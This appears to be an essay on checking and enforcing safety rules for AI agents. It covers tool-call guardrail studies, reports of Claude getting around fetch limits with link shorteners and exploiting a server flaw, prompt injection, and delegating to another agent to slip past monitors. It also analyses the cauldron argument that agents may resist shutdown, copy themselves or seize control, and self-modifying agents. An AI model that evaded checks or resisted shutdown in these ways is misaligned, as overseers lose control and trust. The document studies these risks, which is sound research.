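Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. They used 115 tasks from a shop and 50 from an airline, and for each setting they wrote 17 more in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. They compared Agent-C with two other guardrails. AgentSpec checks each call against hand-written rules, while DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether the agent is following the policy. The table shows the results for the shop, with the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent.

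| Guardrail | Ordinary tasks: kept the policy | Ordinary tasks: kept the policy and finished | Malicious users: did the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

With Agent-C, all five models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, followed the policy in 100% of runs. Without a guardrail, Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 93% of the shop's ordinary tasks but in only 24% of those with a malicious user. In one task with a malicious user, it violated its instructions by trying to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account.

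Agent-C refuses every call that would break its rules, so it should achieve 100% compliance if the rules are right. The share of tasks that agents finished is more informative, because a monitor that blocked everything would also comply perfectly. Agent-C usually raised this share. One exception was Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, where AgentSpec did slightly better, with 38.7% against Agent-C's 35.8%. Runs with Qwen3-32B took 44% longer under Agent-C than without a guardrail.

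Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 tasks from seven kinds of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. The policy permits some of the tasks and forbids others. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Finished permitted tasks | Correctly blocked forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
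| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of Gemini, putting the policy in the instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is an advantage of a monitor whose decisions don't depend on the agent's model. But ContrAgent couldn't make the weaker agent more capable, and the share of permitted tasks the agent finished fell to 68%.

The 98% may overstate how much the rules cover. When Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to 5,435 recorded runs in which 23 models had broken a policy, the rules caught about 75% of the violations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 55%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules, since correcting the most influential predicate raised the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points. (Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the software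 from which they developed ContrAgent.)

A third study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), also used τ-bench but had much worse results. Its agents were two small open models, and the checker was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. The checker intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they rarely found an acceptable way to finish. Most violations by the more successful agents involved making up user IDs to get past the identity check.

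Two features of this design help explain the difference from Agent-C. After three rejected attempts, the monitor let the last one through so the session could continue, though Sah and colleagues still counted any resulting violation. Agent-C never lets a rejected attempt through, and its rules also compare the user with the order's recorded owner, so an invented ID would fail. But the studies used different models and simulated customers, so we can't tell how much each feature matters.

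In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce requirements on agents. They treat the result from Sah and colleagues as one of the field's most important findings but note that no other group has replicated it. They give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

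### When a model judges the predicate

A simple program can test whether a refund exceeds $42 but not whether a reply is misleading, so developers often use another model to evaluate predicates of the second kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts by a model to escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

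A rule with a predicate like this is only as reliable as the classifier. Even a small chance of a miss adds up over many attempts, as in the previous section, and a model may repeat a kind of attempt that has worked. Alerting people after the first flagged attempt helps because they can stop the system before it makes many more.

Sometimes the monitor relies on evidence from the agent itself. Several τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool whose only function is to record that the customer has agreed. If the agent calls this tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the monitor wrongly records consent and allows the next action. The identity rule has a similar gap. It accepts a lookup with any email address, so an agent that found Bob's address somewhere could use it to verify Alice as Bob.

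### When a model writes the rule

Few companies employ people who can write temporal logic, so researchers have language models translate policies into formulas. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the main bottleneck. They cite a test in which models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. A monitor would enforce a grammatically valid rule even if its meaning were wrong.

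GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models seem to do better. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. With these rules, an agent using Qwen3-8B kept the policy in every run and finished 42.1% of the tasks, the same results as with hand-written rules. But the test covered only one policy and only ordinary customers, who had no reason to look for gaps.

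Xiao and colleagues add a program that translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review, and another that tests whether all the rules can be satisfied together. The second program finds contradictions but not omissions. It also doesn't show that an agent could follow the rules whatever its tools return, because a requirement without contradictions can still be unrealizable.

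People can also write rules they don't much care about. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 often completed a task in all four attempts, but never without breaking at least one rule. In nearly every successful run, it broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that ban, it completed between 19% and 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violation, depending on the domain.

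### When the rule covers the call but not the effect

A monitor of tool calls controls what an agent asks its tools to do, but people usually care about the results. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on which web pages its tool could fetch. A shortened link is a different address that leads to the same page, so a rule that checks addresses can block the original and allow the shortened one.

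The report groups the unintended actions into four categories. In another of these, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In the remaining two, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Still, an agent that treats a blocked call as an obstacle will look for another call with the same effect, so the people writing the rules have to anticipate every such call.

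An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden tool call. ContrAgent's tests included attacks that hide instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. Across 22 models, its rules reduced the success rate of these attacks from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call but, for example, wrote what the attacker wanted in its reply. Allegrini and colleagues describe another route, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has access. A monitor that checks each agent separately may find nothing wrong with either.

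The rule is harder to avoid when it is enforced closer to the effect. If the payment system itself refuses refunds to unverified accounts, it doesn't matter which tool or agent sends the request. Developers can also remove the means of causing the effect. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Without a connection, a model can't reach a real website by any sequence of calls, but it also can't do work that needs the web.

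### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious approach would be to prove properties of an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with three additional components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

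In the reservoir example, the rules for the gate and the weather are the world model, the requirement that the level stay between 1 and 6 is the specification, and the table of nine states and 18 steps is the proof. A monitor of tool calls, by contrast, has a specification but no world model, so it can't determine what a permitted call will lead to.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple's direction to develop this approach. Its proposed uses include running an electricity grid.

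The main criticism is that no adequate world model exists for the harms people fear most. To prove that a refund agent never pays an impostor, we would need a model of how impostors behave, including tricks that nobody has tried yet. To prove that an AI system never manipulates anyone, we would need a mathematical description of how people respond to what they read. A proof based on a wrong model could also lead people to trust the system too much.

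Supporters reply that a world model can allow a range of possibilities instead of predicting everything. The reservoir model, for example, allows each hour to be either wet or dry. The system can also run alongside a monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a simple, safe backup if they don't match. The betting monitor from the previous section could make this comparison. AI systems could also help write the models, with people reviewing the results.

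These replies are persuasive for a reservoir or an electricity grid, where engineers know the physics and can often say what a safe backup would do. They are weaker for an agent that talks to people. A model that allowed every possible human response would be too broad to prove much, and a narrower one might leave out the response that matters. A monitor may also detect a mistake only after the harm is done.

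In 2026, the programme's goal was still distant for agents built on language models. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task, and that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Most methods that check an agent before it runs need a fixed workflow, but most agents decide what to do as they go, so there is no complete workflow to check. For fixed workflows, one such method, AgentProof, can check up to 5,000 steps in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a rule about human approval.

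The verifier may be the easiest of the three components to build. King and Koutavas showed that language models can already propose invariants for a separate program to check. But no program can check a specification against what people meant, or a world model against events that haven't happened yet. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, GPT-5 translated plans into formal models and was very accurate at judging whether the plans met their requirements, but nobody had verified that the formal models matched the plans.

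## What happens when an AI is given "keep this true" as its goal?

A monitor or a shield enforces a condition on a system from outside. A developer could instead give an AI agent the condition as its goal and let the agent decide how to meet it. Such an agent could do more for the town's reservoir than a shield that only replaces bad commands, because it could also repair the gate or clear a blocked pipe. But a capable agent may use methods that nobody intended. There is an argument that this danger is greater when the goal is to keep something true than when it is to get something done.

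### Returning to a condition and never leaving it

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines goal-seeking without asking what a system wants or intends. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the right answer. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because shifting one ball changes where they all come to rest.

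This definition covers only systems that keep a condition true by returning to it after a disturbance. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but Flint doesn't count the capped bottle as an optimizing system. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out doesn't come back.

The reservoir policies from the section on risk show the difference. The original policy never leaves its nine safe states but may not recover from a flood, so a system can satisfy "always" without being an optimizing system. The corrected policy also returns to those states from three others, so it fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with 12 states in the basin and nine targets. That definition allows the flood that happens before the level comes down, so an optimizing system can violate "always" many times.

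Flint counts systems that settle into an endless loop through target states, as well as those that come to rest in one. Every physical system runs down eventually, so Flint suggests that the definition could specify a finite horizon for this tendency.

A review published below the essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. The definition would count a spreading infection as an optimizing system, although bacteria can't work out how to pursue the same outcome in an unfamiliar world. This objection matters here because the danger comes from agents that can discover new ways to achieve their goals. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, but it can't discover that locking the door would stop people from letting the heat out.

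### "Fill the cauldron" and "keep it full"

In the Google talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the example of a broom in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants the broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Soares supposes that the broom runs a program that searches for actions with a high expected score, where the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

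The broom might keep fetching water even though extra water earns no extra points. If it assigns a probability of 99.9% to the cauldron being full, its expected score is 0.999, and it can raise this slightly by fetching more water, since the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Soares's formula doesn't specify when the cauldron has to be full, so it could describe either of two goals. "Fill it" gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full at some time, while "keep it full" gives a score of 1 only if the cauldron, once full, stays full forever.

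A broom told to fill a cauldron has succeeded permanently once the cauldron is full, but a broom told to keep it full can fail at any later moment, because water evaporates and somebody may steal the cauldron. To have any chance of keeping it full forever, the broom must keep reducing the risk of failure, which may take more resources and more control over anyone who could interfere.

If the broom can't reduce the risk fast enough, every plan has a probability of 0 of keeping the cauldron full forever, so all plans score the same. A developer might therefore award a point for each day the cauldron stays full. With a constant daily risk of 1 in 1,000, it stays full for about 1,000 days on average. Halving the risk adds 1,000 days, and halving it again adds another 2,000. Each halving earns more points than the last, whereas a "fill it" broom that already has a 99.9% chance of success can raise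 that probability by at most 0.001.

Shutdown can also lower an AI's expected score much more when its goal is to keep the cauldron full than when its goal is to fill it. Soares argues that a system that predicts its surroundings well will recognise that being switched off lowers its expected score, and so has an incentive to prevent it, for instance by copying itself or misleading its programmers. Suppose the cauldron is now full, and staying on would let a "fill it" broom raise its certainty of this from 99.9% to 99.99%. Shutdown would then lower its expected score by 0.0009. A "keep it full" broom that has to replace evaporating water would lose its whole chance of success.

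If the program also subtracts 0.01 for the effort of resisting, the "fill it" broom accepts shutdown, but the "keep it full" broom resists whenever resisting would raise its chance of success by more than one percentage point.

### Do one-off goals, deadlines and thresholds help?

In that example, the "fill it" broom accepts shutdown because of the penalty for effort. Without such a penalty, a gain of 0.0009 is reason enough to resist. Soares's main point about the cauldron is that maximising an expected score makes even a limited task open-ended, because some doubt always remains and more resources can reduce it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise argues that nearly all goals can be better met with more resources.

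The claim that maintenance goals are more dangerous is correct in that they create larger incentives, but one-off goals create incentives of the same kind. The size matters if the agent weighs the goal against costs or other goals. An agent that only maximises one score will act for any gain in that score.

A deadline removes some of the incentives. If the cauldron only has to stay full until noon, a fortress that takes a year to build is useless, and the broom has no reason to resist shutdown in the afternoon. But at eleven, it can still gain from posting another guard, and it would still lose nearly everything if it were shut down. Anything it builds in the morning may also keep running after noon.

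The developer could also tell the broom that a probability of 99% is enough. A lid and a lock may then meet the threshold, but a fortress that gives 99.9999% also meets it, and the goal doesn't rank one above the other. The developer needs another rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as picking the one with the fewest side effects. Soares lists related ideas, including ways to stop a system from trying too hard, as open research problems.

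With unlimited time, the threshold may not limit the broom at all. If every plan leaves a daily risk above some fixed level, no plan can keep the cauldron full forever with 99% probability, and a broom required to reach that threshold will never stop trying. Combining the threshold with a deadline works better. To keep the cauldron full for a year with 99% probability, the daily risk must be at most about 1 in 36,000, and for ten years about 1 in 363,000. An engineer can work out whether a lid and a lock bring the risk that low.

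### Goals with a set range

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Living things survive by *homeostasis*, keeping quantities such as body temperature within a range, since too much is as harmful as too little. Pihlakas argues that AI systems with several goals of this kind would be safer than systems that maximise something without limit.

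In a simple version, each quantity xᵢ has a target tᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the agent tries to keep the total penalty low:

w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …

With weights of 1, being 10 units off on one quantity gives a penalty of 100, while being 5 units off on each of two quantities gives only 50. The agent therefore does best by attending to whichever quantity is furthest from its target, and excess food can't make up for a lack of water.

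An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would stop at 100, because making more would also take it away from its target. Once every quantity is near its target, the agent has nothing left to do. Pihlakas also wants such agents to assume that people may change the targets. Planning far ahead would then often be counterproductive, and the agent would have little reason to stop people from changing the targets.

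A target range would fix part of the problem with the broom. If the water had to stay between 95 and 100 litres, adding an extra bucket just in case could violate the goal. But the range limits only the amount of water, so the broom could still put any amount of effort into keeping the water within it.

A comment below the post makes this objection with the example of an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and which is slightly averse to every action. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, because that would take too much work. But it could copy its own code, remove this aversion from the copy, and let the copy build the fortress. Giving the AI other goals doesn't help, since it can pursue them while the copy works.

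The squared penalty discourages the agent from going to extremes, but it can also strengthen the case for a fortress, because it makes rare, large losses count heavily. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of taking all 100 paperclips. The penalty for that loss is 100², or 10,000, so the expected penalty on the first day is 10, about the same as the penalty for a certain shortfall of three paperclips.

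Pihlakas replies that an agent that creates a copy is responsible for what the copy does. The copy should also respect the original's other goals, and a fortress would use resources needed for those goals. Besides, whoever ordered the paperclips probably means to take them away. Pihlakas regards homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

The reply is convincing only if the agent's goals cover everything the fortress might damage. Soares quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system will often set variables missing from its objective to extreme values. If none of the agent's goals covers the neighbours' land, the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from building on it.

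Much of the safety that Pihlakas describes also seems to come from not planning far ahead. A thermostat responds only to the present temperature, so it never builds defenses against future threats. But a maintenance goal usually requires some planning. A reservoir operator who looks only one hour ahead, for example, can empty the reservoir. Designers would therefore need an agent that looks far enough ahead to close the reservoir's gate in time, but not so far that buying up the surrounding valley to protect the water level becomes worthwhile.

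Pihlakas recognises that a need bounded today can return tomorrow, so the total over time may be unbounded. Pihlakas also notes that an AI can pursue safety too far, for example by using all available resources to check that it is completely safe, and therefore wants the value of additional checking to diminish too.

### What language models did in homeostatic tasks

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested agents in a simulated 5-by-5 grid. In the simplest task, eating always earned points. In others, the agent lost points if it had eaten or drunk too little or too much.

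The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. At each step, it received a text description of its surroundings and its internal levels and answered with one action. It practised for 400 steps with its rewards visible, then took a 400-step test with them hidden. Nine other agents each trained by reinforcement learning for a million steps. The table gives the average score per step in the test.

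| Task | Random actions | Best of the nine trained agents | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

GPT-4o-mini could clearly find food, but it did worse than random actions once it had to stop eating at the right time. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible. The trained agents failed too, so the difficulty wasn't specific to language models. GPT-4o-mini had only one trial per task for budget reasons, so small differences in its scores mean little.

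Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map. At each step, the model read the current level of a quantity and replied with an amount to add. The level then also changed at random. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku each did ten runs of 100 steps and could see the full history.

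With one quantity, both models mostly kept the level near its target. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes let one rise far beyond its target, often after managing well for many steps. In one run, GPT-4o-mini began adding 5 more units each time than the time before, with a few interruptions. That quantity finished 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the other stayed close to its target. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for the amount it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

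Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation. The outcome is similar, but the cause must be different, because a system maximising its points would have stopped. One of their hypotheses is that the model imitates its own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. The experiments show that two small models from 2024 could fail to follow a target range, but they don't test whether a capable agent would build a fortress to protect one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how many runs failed.

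*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes related problems in newer models. It covers Vending-Bench, in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model goes off course in some runs and rarely recovers. These failures have no clear link to how full the model's context window is, and the failures in *BioBlue* also happened long before the window was full.

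*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure, but they often drifted from it when their history showed a weaker agent doing so. This fits the hypothesis that models imitate their history. The paper also warns that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct.

### The same formula as an objective or a constraint

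Suppose φ is the condition "nobody has made a payment without approval". Designers can use it in two ways:

- *As an objective:* the agent chooses whichever policy gives the highest probability that φ always holds.
- *As a constraint:* whatever else the agent is doing, it never takes an action that makes φ false.

With the objective, other people's unapproved payments count as much as the agent's own. The agent can raise its score by taking over the payment system or locking out careless employees, and it has a reason to resist shutdown because someone might make an unapproved payment while it is off. The constraint only requires the agent not to make unapproved payments itself. Shutdown can't violate it, because an agent that is off doesn't pay anyone. The arguments about the cauldron therefore apply to the objective but not to the constraint.

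The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for moral rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A goal of minimising violations allows a person to violate somebody's rights if doing so prevents more violations elsewhere. The *side constraint* view "forbids you to violate these moral constraints in the pursuit ...".

Course notes from Pomona College illustrate this with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people, but only by executing one innocent person. If the goal is to minimise innocent deaths, the sheriff should carry out the execution, other consequences aside. Under the side constraint, the sheriff must not. Nor does the constraint require the sheriff to save the ten, so Pomona College's notes on Nozick conclude that there is no conflict between duties. (An objective that considered only whether any innocent person dies would be indifferent, because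 somebody dies either way.)

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics combines a constraint on a robot's own actions, that it may not injure a human, with an objective, that it may not allow a human to come to harm through inaction. MIRI's *AI Alignment* contrasts the law with the cauldron goal and notes that the law would require a robot to optimise everything in space and time. A constraint against injuring people would not require this on its own.

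In the 1990s, AI planning researchers tried to formalise the First Law and defined two narrower instructions, "dont-disturb" and "restore". The table compares them with a maintenance objective, using the condition that an office door is closed.

| Instruction | May the agent open the door? | What if the door was already open? |
|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb | no | the agent may leave it open |
| restore | yes, if it closes the door afterwards | the agent may leave it open |
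| maintenance objective | only if this keeps the door closed more in the long run | the agent closes it and tries to stop people opening it |

"Restore" suits a door but not a leaked password, since the agent can't undo the leak.

A constraint can also give the worse result. An agent that maximises the probability of never having an overflow would repair the worn gate from the section on rewards, despite the 10% risk that the repair causes one. An agent with a constraint against any action that might cause an overflow would leave the gate alone, and the reservoir would eventually overflow, so most towns would probably choose the repair.

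Designers can combine the two uses by limiting the actions the agent can use to keep the condition true. For example, when the reservoir is at level 5 with the gate closed, its shield permits only the command "open", so the agent has to look after the reservoir as well as avoid harm. But the agent can only issue gate commands, so it can't respond to the risk of a flood by taking control of the valley.

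A constraint can turn back into an objective during training. Suppose developers reward an agent with one point for every step on which it makes no unapproved payment. If it earns no points while it is off, shutdown lowers its total reward, even though it wouldn't break the rule. An agent that minimises its own violations over time might also make one unapproved payment today to avoid making five tomorrow. To avoid this, the constraint has to apply to each action separately.

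Designers must also decide which actions count as the agent's own. Soares describes a broom that technically obeys an order to suspend itself, while a second agent it built earlier keeps filling the cauldron. A constraint on the broom prevents this only if building such an agent also counts as a violation.

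## Does the property survive when the system changes itself?

The 18 steps that proved the reservoir safe all assumed one fixed policy. If the program that controls the gate can rewrite itself, those steps cover only its first version. The same problem arises when an AI agent edits its own instructions, keeps learning while in use or builds another system to take over its work.

Induction over steps can still work if we make the program part of the state. A state then consists of the level, the gate's position and the code now running, and a step may change the code. For the level to stay between 1 and 6 forever, the first program must belong to a set in which every program keeps the level in that range while it runs and replaces itself only with programs from the set. This definition is circular but harmless, like that of a controlled invariant set.

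For the gate, this is easy to check. A new version qualifies if it takes over in one of the nine safe states, sends only the commands listed as safe for the current state, and applies the same check before replacing itself. The check becomes hard when each version is meant to be more capable than the last. Suppose the next version will also repair the gate, order parts and deal with emergencies that nobody has listed. The current version can't check all those actions in advance, so it needs a general reason to approve the next one, for example that the next version acts only after proving an action safe.

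### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor's proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

In that design, an agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only if T proves the action safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same theory. Let □P mean "T proves P". The agent knows that the successor will take an action a only if □safe(a). To conclude that the successor's actions really are safe, it needs T to prove

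□safe(a) → safe(a)

for every action a that the successor might take. This looks like a modest request, since the agent already relies on T's proofs for its own actions. But Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Let P be the statement "leaving the gate open for a week is safe". If T proves "if P is provable, then P is true", T also proves P. The same holds for every other action, however dangerous. A consistent theory can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements it already proves. To approve its successor, the agent would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, which is the work it wanted to delegate.

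The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- T proves that if "P → Q" and P are both provable, so is Q.
- T proves □P → □□P.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L. L is the sentence "if L is provable, then P", so T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. Kurt Gödel showed how to build such sentences in arithmetic. Now assume that T proves □P → P.

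1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, □L is also provable, by the third fact.
3. Combining these by the second fact, P is provable. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it also proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By the first fact, T then proves □L.
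7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

In the special case where P is "0 = 1", a theory that could prove its own consistency would prove □P → P, and would therefore prove 0 = 1.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegating to another agent is harder than accepting one of its judgements, because the delegating agent has to affirm every judgement the other might ever make. An agent that wants to rewrite its own code has the same problem, and it can't even affirm that the reasoning it uses now is sound.

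### Ways around the theorem and what they cost

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus every statement of the form "if T proves P, then P". An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. We can build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, but after ten replacements the last agent reasons in T, and the series has no weaker theory for its successor to use. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, though it was supposed to be more capable.

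Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to make such a chain of agents endless while keeping the strength of every agent's proof system at or above a chosen level. Löb's theorem still applies to each agent, so none can fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

Another approach is to change the rules of reasoning. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referring sentences, Löb's argument shows that it knows every sentence, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid this. Keeping the assumption means giving up something else the proof uses, such as one of the three facts, so the agent can no longer draw some ordinary conclusions.

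Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much. If the successor may use only proofs of up to k symbols, T can prove "if P has such a proof, then P" by checking all proofs of that length. But their number grows exponentially with k, so the agent is again doing its successor's work in advance. A single argument covering all large k would take less work, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded form of Löb's theorem, due to Critch, that rules this out. If the theory proves for all large k that a statement is true whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols, then for all large enough k the statement has such a proof.

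That paper uses the theorem to establish trust. It considers a program that cooperates with another if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When the program faces a copy of itself, "if our cooperation is provable, we cooperate" is true by construction, so by the theorem the proof exists and both cooperate. This works because finding the proof causes the cooperation, whereas finding a proof that an action is safe does not make the reservoir safer.

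An agent could also accept less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic self-trust as a partial way around the obstacle, and the paper's own construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited horizon. However, doubt accumulates over many replacements, just as a constant risk per step does.

### A checker that no version can rewrite

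The remaining option is to require a proof about what the successor will do, rather than ask whether it reasons soundly. A fixed program checks the proof, and no version of the system may change that program. A new gate controller can then come from any source, including a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it has a proof that it sends only safe commands. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes that such a restriction could mean limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

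This avoids Löb's obstacle because no version has to prove the checker sound. The system's designers decide once to rely on the checker, for reasons outside the system. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) gives a working example. Its agents try to prove theorems and rewrite their own methods from one generation to the next. A part they can't edit checks every proof with Lean, a proof-checking program, and only that part determines whether an agent has solved a problem. The first agent made a single attempt at each proof and had no way to repair mistakes, so any better strategy later had to come from the rewriting.

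*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to releases of a software system. Its developers reran the same checks after each of six releases, and the original safety invariants still held without modification each time.

A fixed checker will reject some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always reaches a decision can accept all updates that improve an arbitrary system and reject all others. Their proof builds an update that runs the checker on the update itself. The update then fails at its task if the checker accepts it and succeeds if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. A randomized checker can't solve the problem either, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Gumbau Mezquita likewise proves that no algorithm can always determine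 whether self-modification preserves safety, and adds that handing the decision to a more capable supervisor raises the same question about the supervisor.

For safety, wrongly rejecting an update is less serious than wrongly accepting one. If a checker rejects Moser and colleagues' update, the system misses an improvement but stays as safe as it was.

Checking only a limited number of steps is riskier. Moser and colleagues show that it restores the guarantees for a score measured over those steps, but that every accepted update in a series can raise this score while lowering the true one. Suppose a town tests each new gate controller for 24 hours and installs it if it holds the reservoir's water level steadier than the last. Each new controller could pass this test and still be more likely than the last to flood the valley within a year. An inductive proof also covers what happens after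 the first day, but it needs a model of the reservoir.

Where nobody has such a model, another AI system often has to judge the update. *DoppelVet* (2026) studies agents that save changes to their own programs and memories, and finds that two changes can look identical to the checker but differ in safety. Before an update is saved, its method constructs such a look-alike, runs both versions from the same state and compares the results. In tests with nine different models as the checker, this caught more harmful updates than judging each update alone.

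Some researchers doubt that Löb's theorem matters for AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic, and that an agent's proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a fair objection to building agents that act only on proofs, but it applies less to a proof checker placed around a learned system, which is how the Lean agents work. A statistical agent also still has to decide how far to rely on a successor whose reasoning it can't follow.

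### When an agent keeps its own goals

Even if an agent can judge its successors correctly, it may not want them to share its goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will want its future versions to share its goals, because those goals are then more likely to be met. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent wants this depends on how it evaluates the future.

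They describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its *utility function*, the rule that scores outcomes, with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. Whether the agent sends the command depends on which of three designs it has.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its future actions to come from | What it does |
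|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its future policy | sends the command |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | is indifferent, so may send it by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | doesn't send it |

The realistic agent values winning now, and it foresees that it would stop trying to win if it adopted the new utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

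The theorem assumes that the agent can predict what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out that the agent will tamper with the chess program to make it report a win, since that changes what the agent observes but not its utility function.

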